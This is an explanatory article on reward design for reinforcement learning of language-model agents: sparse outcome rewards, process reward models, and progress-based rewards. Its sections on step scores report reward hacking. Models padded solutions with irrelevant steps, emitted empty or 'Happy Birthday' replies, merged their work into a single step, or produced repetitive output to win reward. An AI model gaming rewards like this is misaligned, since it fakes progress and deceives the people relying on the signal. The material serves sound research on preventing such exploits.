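Unlike a robot that sees only one camera image, a language-model agent usually has a memory of the task, because its input includes a transcript of its earlier actions and their results. In each turn, the model writes text and calls a tool, such as a search engine or a command line, and the tool's output is added to the transcript. A long task takes tens or hundreds of turns. The reward is often sparse because a program checks only the final result, for example by running tests on the finished code.

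### Groups in which every attempt fails

Many of these agents train with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics problems. The model makes G attempts at the same task, and attempt i, with reward R_i, gets the advantage

$$\hat A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

PPO usually needs a second large network to estimate values. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, which saves memory and computation. If only the final result earns reward, every token (a word or piece of a word) in an attempt gets the same advantage.

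Suppose a model makes eight attempts and one succeeds, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The successful attempt gets an advantage of 2.65 and each failure gets −0.38. An attempt that was one command away from success gets the same −0.38 as an attempt that did nothing. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

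If each attempt succeeds with probability p, all G attempts in a group fail with probability (1 − p)^G. Hu, Pramanick and colleagues (2026) point out in *TEV* that this is 66% for eight attempts at a success rate of 5%, and 92% at 1%. Doubling the group to 16 attempts still leaves a 44% chance that all of them fail at a success rate of 5%. On one type of data-repair task, they ran 24 groups of eight attempts with a 27-billion-parameter model, half of them after training. None of the 192 attempts earned the final reward.

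Engineers often discard groups the model can't learn from and sample new ones. At a success rate of 1%, it takes about 13 groups, or roughly 100 attempts, to get one the model can learn from. With a reward for partial progress, the model can also learn from failed attempts.

### Where step scores come from

A process reward model scores each step of a language model's work. Training one requires labels for individual steps, and the most direct source is human judgement. PRM800K, a public dataset, contains human labels for whether each step of a mathematical solution is correct. Such labels are expensive, and a person would take much longer to follow a long agent transcript than a mathematical solution.

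A program can label steps automatically by having a model finish a partial solution several times and counting how often the answer is right. If six of eight continuations succeed, the last step gets a score of 0.75. This score estimates the value of the position, so using it as the reward at every step rewards the level of progress, as in the corridor example. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, give the example of a step that only restates the question. A strong model's chance of success is as high after the step as before it, so the step gets a high score without making any progress. They also report that earlier automatic step rewards had improved on outcome rewards by only 1–2%.

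Setlur and colleagues instead score a step by how much it changes the chance of success under another model, which they call the prover, μ:

$$A^{\mu}(s_h, a_h) = Q^{\mu}(s_h, a_h) - Q^{\mu}(s_{h-1}, a_{h-1})$$

Here s is the solution so far, a is the next step, and Q is the prover's success rate after that step. Restating the question now scores about zero. A step that raises the success rate from 20% to 40% scores 0.2, while a step that lowers it from 60% to 55% scores −0.05, even though the resulting success rate is higher in the second case.

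The prover has to differ from the model being trained. Training on the final outcome already computes the model's own advantages, so adding them to the reward provides no new information. A very weak prover fails after almost any step, and a very strong one succeeds after almost any step, so neither one's success rate distinguishes good steps from bad.

One way to get a suitable prover is to let the original model make K attempts and keep the best. Suppose the model succeeds 5% of the time after step A and 20% of the time after step B. With four attempts and a perfect check of each one, the success rates become 19% and 59%, which separates the steps more clearly. With 100 attempts they become 99% and almost 100%, and the difference nearly disappears.

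Training adds the prover's advantage, multiplied by a weight, to the usual outcome reward. On mathematics problems, this method needed five to six times fewer samples than training with an outcome reward model, and accuracy was more than 6% higher. The reward always included the final outcome, so the result does not show that step scores can replace it.

### How models exploit step scores

If a solution's return is the sum of its step scores, a model can raise it by adding steps. According to the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), models produce many extra steps that are correct but irrelevant. For example, a wrong solution with step scores of 0.9, 0.8 and −0.5 totals 1.2. Adding two irrelevant steps scored at 0.9 each would raise the total to 3.0, even though the answer would still be wrong.

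Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) saw a similar failure in practice in *Stop Summation*. In one of their examples, a solution began with three steps of general thinking, followed by six steps of work that contained mistakes. The process reward model gave the thinking high scores and the mistakes low ones. Training on the sum of these scores therefore made the thinking more likely and the work less likely. Like a robot that hovers at a drawer handle without opening the drawer, the model eventually only thought about problems and did not solve them.

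Their method, PURE, scores a solution by its weakest step. If step w has the lowest score of all n steps, the return from step t is

$$G_t = \begin{cases} \min(r_t, \dots, r_n) & \text{if } t \le w \\ 0 & \text{if } t > w \end{cases}$$

The wrong solution above now gets −0.5, no matter how many good steps the model adds. In practice, Cheng and colleagues use a weighted sum that puts nearly all the weight on the lowest score, so that existing training code needs little change.

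Researchers trained a process reward model on PRM800K and used it to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a seven-billion-parameter mathematics model, on about 8,000 problems.

| Reward | Average accuracy on five mathematics tests |
|---|---|
| No further training | 39.5% |
| Sum of step scores | About 30% after 80 training steps |
| Checked answers for every problem | 48.3% |
| Weakest step | 49.3% |
| Weakest step, plus checked answers for a tenth of the problems | 53.3% |

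With the sum, training collapsed after 25 training steps, even when the model also received checked answers for some problems. With the weakest step, the model matched the accuracy of training on checked answers alone on one of the tests, in about 30% of the training steps.

Almost all of the combined method's lead in the table comes from one test, AMC23, where it scored 82.5% and the alternatives scored 60%. The three methods' averages on the other four tests were within a percentage point of each other. The combined method also had the highest average with two other starting models, by smaller margins.

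Scoring a solution by its weakest step delayed reward hacking, but it still eventually occurred in every run that used step scores alone. In the run with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it happened at training step 270, when the process reward rose while the rate of correct answers fell sharply. The model had learned to reply with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. The process reward model gave these replies high scores because it processes text from left to right and cannot detect that no solution will follow. The table gives each run's best saved version, so it does not include this late decline. Because the lowest step score sets the solution's score, further work can lower that score but never raise it, which may add to the incentive to stop early.

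The way a program divides text into steps can also create an exploit. Comparing each step's score with the average score per step in other solutions penalized longer solutions more, so the model wrote its whole solution as a single step.

Checking final answers also misses some failures. In a run that combined answer checking with doubled step scores, the model began to produce long, repetitive solutions whose final answers were correct. The checker accepted them, and training collapsed within five steps. The process reward model didn't catch the repetition either, because its training data contained nothing like it.

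### Learned step rewards over many turns

Continuation labels are harder to get for an agent than for a mathematics problem. To continue from turn 20, a program has to restore the files, web pages or database to their state at that turn, then let the agent work to the end. Eight continuations from each turn of a 50-turn attempt would take 400 runs. If the agent solves the task only 5% of the time, all eight continuations from an early turn will fail about two thirds of the time, so many early labels will be zero.

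Researchers have tried to avoid this problem. According to *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment, SWEET-RL trains a critic that has information the agent lacks. ITPO derives a reward for each turn from final outcomes without training a separate reward model. In tutoring and recommendation tasks, it performed about as well as critics trained on individual turns, using a fraction of the computation. *PAIR* (2026) computes step rewards from the agent's internal representations, so it doesn't need complete continuations or a language model as judge.

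These methods still optimise an estimate of progress, and *RSPO* (2026) warns that dense step rewards can conflict with the final outcome. One precaution is to add step scores only when a group's outcome rewards produce no learning signal, as ARBOR does for search agents. Another is to keep the estimate out of the reward. *Process Reward Informed Tree Rollout for Effective Multi-Turn RL* (2026) uses step scores only to decide where to make further attempts, and trains on the unchanged final outcome. A misleading score then wastes computing time, but the agent cannot gain reward by raising the score.

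Combining reward sources can also help. *From Reasoning to Agentic* describes work by Wei and colleagues in which programmed checks and a language-model judge each scored the parts of the task where they were most reliable. The combination did significantly better than either source alone.

### Progress computed from a hidden answer

In some environments, a program can measure progress exactly. Hu and colleagues wrote programs that create each task from its answer. For a data-repair task, the program builds a complete and correct retail database, writes the data out as ordinary files, and damages them in recorded ways, for example by deleting or duplicating records. The agent has to rebuild the database from the damaged files. The program has the correct output for each stage, so it can grade the agent's files after every turn.

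The progress measure, or potential, is

$$\Phi(s) = \sum_{v} w_v\, \tilde c_v(s)$$

where v runs over the stages of the task and the weights w_v add up to 1. The score c̃_v is the lowest score among stage v and all the stages it depends on, so a correct summary built on a wrong table earns nothing. Each turn earns the change in Φ, multiplied by 0.25. Φ starts at zero, so the total reward for an attempt τ that ends in state s_T is

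$$R(\tau) = \mathbb{1}[\tau \text{ passes}] + 0.25\,\Phi(s_T)$$

The first term is 1 if the agent submits a result that passes the final check, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose four failed attempts end with potentials of 0.05, 0.26, 0.69 and 0.90. With the final reward alone, all four advantages are zero, but with the progress term they are −1.26, −0.64, 0.64 and 1.26, so training favours the attempts that got further. In all 24 groups with no final reward, the potential varied between attempts.

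The potential at the end of an attempt stays in the reward, so this is not strictly potential-based shaping. Setting that final potential to zero would give all failed attempts the same total again. A passing attempt gets 1.25 and a failing one at most 0.25, so any success scores higher than any failure, but a less successful policy can still have a higher expected reward. Suppose one policy succeeds 10% of the time and its failures end with an average potential of 0.9, while another succeeds 20% of the time and its failures end with an average of 0.1. Their expected rewards are 0.33 and 0.27, so training would favour the first policy. Hu and colleagues show that this can happen only when the success rates differ by less than 20 percentage points.

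Before a task was accepted, its progress measure also had to give a score of zero to each of 14 ways of cheating, such as copying the input files or submitting empty output. A trained agent could still find a way to cheat that these tests did not cover.

The rewards were compared using a nine-billion-parameter model, which was then tested on 18 long computing and mathematics tasks from Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark for professional work.

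| Training reward | Average score | Tasks solved in at least one of five attempts | GPU-hours per training step |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 6% | – |
| Final success only | 0.25 | 6% | 16.7 |
| Level of progress at every turn | 0.29 | 6% | 9.7 |
| Change in progress | 0.29 | 11% | 9.0 |

Training on the final reward alone did not improve the average score, which includes partial credit, even though each training step took nearly twice as much compute. Rewarding progress did improve it. The evidence about complete solutions is much weaker, because 6% and 11% of the 18 tasks are only one and two tasks.

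Agents rewarded for their level of progress took longer and more often filled their context window before submitting anything. We would expect this if an agent earns reward at every turn that a task stays nearly finished. However, these agents' training also gave each turn credit only for its immediate reward, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rewarding the level of progress.

A 27-billion-parameter model trained with the progress reward solved 16% of the same tasks on a single attempt, up from 12%. On 18 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, it improved from 4% to 10%, while Claude Opus 5 solved 52%. These gains combine the effects of the reward and the new training tasks.

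### Paying for net progress

An agent can also lose ground without damaging any files, for example by forgetting where it saw something. Chen, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *ViStep-RL*, trained agents that inspect a series of images, read text in them and save notes for later turns. Each task has a graph of subgoals. A subgoal counts only if the agent has valid evidence for it and has met all its prerequisites. If V is the set of subgoals and Φ_t is the share that the agent has met after action t, the reward is

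$$r_t = \Phi_t - \Phi_{t-1} - \frac{e_t}{|V|}$$

where e_t is 1 if the action was an error, such as a failed tool call or a wrong answer, and 0 otherwise. During training, Φ also includes partial credit for retrieving the right notes.

In a task with ten equally weighted subgoals, an agent receives a reward of 0.1 for meeting a subgoal, −0.1 for losing it and 0.1 for regaining it. Its total is 0.1, the same as if it had never lost the subgoal.

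The penalty for errors could stall agents in a different way, by discouraging them from attempting new subgoals. In the ten-subgoal task, an attempt with a 40% chance of success and a 60% chance of an error has an expected reward of −0.02, so an agent does better by not trying unless the subgoal leads to later rewards. The published experiments do not test whether this happens.

Chen and colleagues compared their method with GRPO trained on final answers, using the same starting model, tools and number of attempts. Their method also weights each action separately in training, instead of using one advantage for the whole attempt, so they tested the changes to the reward and the weighting separately with a seven-billion-parameter model. The table gives the share of 200 test episodes in which the agent met every subgoal, including the final answer.

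| Reward | One advantage per attempt | Separate weights for actions |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer | 48.5% | 53.5% |
| Net progress | 54.0% | 60.0% |

Before reinforcement learning, the model completed 46.5%. The progress reward added about six points under either training method. It also improved final answers. The full method answered correctly in 67.5% of episodes, compared with 58.0% for standard GRPO.

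A test with a three-billion-parameter model compared rewarding the change in progress with rewarding its level. On 500 episodes, the model completed 25.8% when rewarded for the change, 22.6% when rewarded for the level, and 23.8% with no progress reward, only a penalty for errors. On a separate set of 200 episodes, it completed 15.5%, 12.0% and 12.5%, respectively. Rewarding the level was therefore no better than giving no progress reward, and possibly worse. The exact graph mattered less, since removing the prerequisites from the reward lowered completion only to 25.2% on the first set and 14.5% on the second.

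Both progress measures work only on tasks built with a known answer. A company that wants an agent to investigate a new software fault has no hidden database to compare the agent's files with, so a learned step reward might still be useful there.

### Dense and sparse rewards on TravelPlanner

Some tasks need feedback only at the end. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared four rewards on TravelPlanner, a simulated travel agency. The agent searches for flights, hotels and restaurants, then writes an itinerary. A program checks it against commonsense rules and the customer's requirements, such as a budget.

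The dense reward is the sum of the share of commonsense rules satisfied, the share of requirements satisfied, a bonus for satisfying all of either kind, and a bonus for complete success. The semi-sparse reward keeps only the bonuses. The sparse reward is given only for complete success, and the staged reward starts dense and ends sparse. All four are programmed and computed from the finished itinerary, so even the dense reward gives partial credit for the result rather than for individual searches.

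Wu and colleagues first trained the models to imitate 1,198 successful attempts by a stronger model, then applied reinforcement learning on 1,000 tasks, using GRPO with groups of eight attempts. The table gives success on 1,000 new travel tasks and average accuracy on seven sets of factual questions, which the models answered with a Wikipedia search tool.

| Reward | 1.5B: travel | Questions | 3B: travel | Questions | 7B: travel | Questions |
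|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 6.9% | 11.5% | 12.2% | 30.7% | 19.7% | 41.9% |
| Dense | 33.1% | 24.3% | 47.0% | 31.6% | 62.8% | 36.7% |
| Semi-sparse | 30.1% | 25.6% | 48.2% | 34.2% | 58.9% | 42.9% |
| Sparse | 33.8% | 21.8% | 46.6% | 31.6% | 60.9% | 38.7% |
| Staged | 34.9% | 16.9% | 49.9% | 35.0% | 57.0% | 41.1% |

The staged reward did best for the two smaller models and the dense reward for the largest. Wu and colleagues conclude that feedback on the outcome alone is insufficient for long tasks. But the sparse reward, which gives only that feedback, did better than this conclusion suggests. It came within 1.1, 3.3 and 1.9 percentage points of the best result at the three sizes, and chance could account for much of these differences.

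Imitation probably explains why the sparse reward worked so well. Before imitation, the three models succeeded in at most 0.1% of tasks, so almost every group of eight attempts would have failed completely. At the success rates after imitation, about 56%, 35% and 17% of groups would fail completely if all tasks were equally hard, and more would if difficulty varied. The largest model therefore had plenty of successful attempts to learn from.

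The choice of training tasks has a similar effect. With the three-billion-parameter model and the staged reward, training only on hard tasks led to 25.9% success, compared with 49.9% for a mixture of easy, medium and hard tasks. Discarding groups with equal rewards also helped when success was rare. DAPO, a version of GRPO that does this, raised the smallest model's success from 30.1% to 36.9% under the semi-sparse reward. DAPO did worse than standard GRPO with the two larger models.

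Outside the travel domain, the dense reward lowered the largest model's accuracy on factual questions from 41.9% to 36.7%. Wu and colleagues attribute this to overfitting to the format of travel tasks. But the sparse reward also lowered accuracy, to 38.7%, so density can't fully explain the drop. The staged reward gave the worst result for the smallest model and the best for the middle one. Only the semi-sparse reward outperformed imitation at every size, perhaps because it neither rewards single rules nor depends entirely on rare successes. These results are a weak basis for a general rule because they cover only one kind of task outside travel and no models above seven billion parameters.

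### When a learned step reward is worth using

The case for a learned step reward is strongest when complete success is rare and a program can check only some of the tasks. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, training with step scores and answers for 800 problems worked at least as well as training with answers for all 8,000. Setlur and colleagues' results suggest that step scores can also speed up learning when every answer is available, provided the scores measure how much each step changes another model's chance of success.

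Rewarding the checked final outcome is the better choice once the agent succeeds often enough that most groups of attempts contain both successes and failures. Until then, imitation and easier tasks may raise its success rate without adding a reward it could exploit. If a program can also check intermediate results, rewarding net progress is safer than rewarding a learned estimate of progress, and it needs no labels for individual steps.

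The good results for learned step rewards come from mathematics, where a solution fits in one response and nothing outside the text changes. An agent's mistakes, by contrast, can alter files or use up its budget, and a learned score that overrates routine tool calls can do harm over many more turns. Experiments by Hu and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues show that step rewards can help over many turns, but they used exact measures of progress, so they don't show how much of the gain would remain if a model had to estimate progress from the transcript.

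If an engineer uses a learned step reward, even a few checked tasks are worth keeping, because they can reveal an exploit like the empty replies in Cheng and colleagues' runs.
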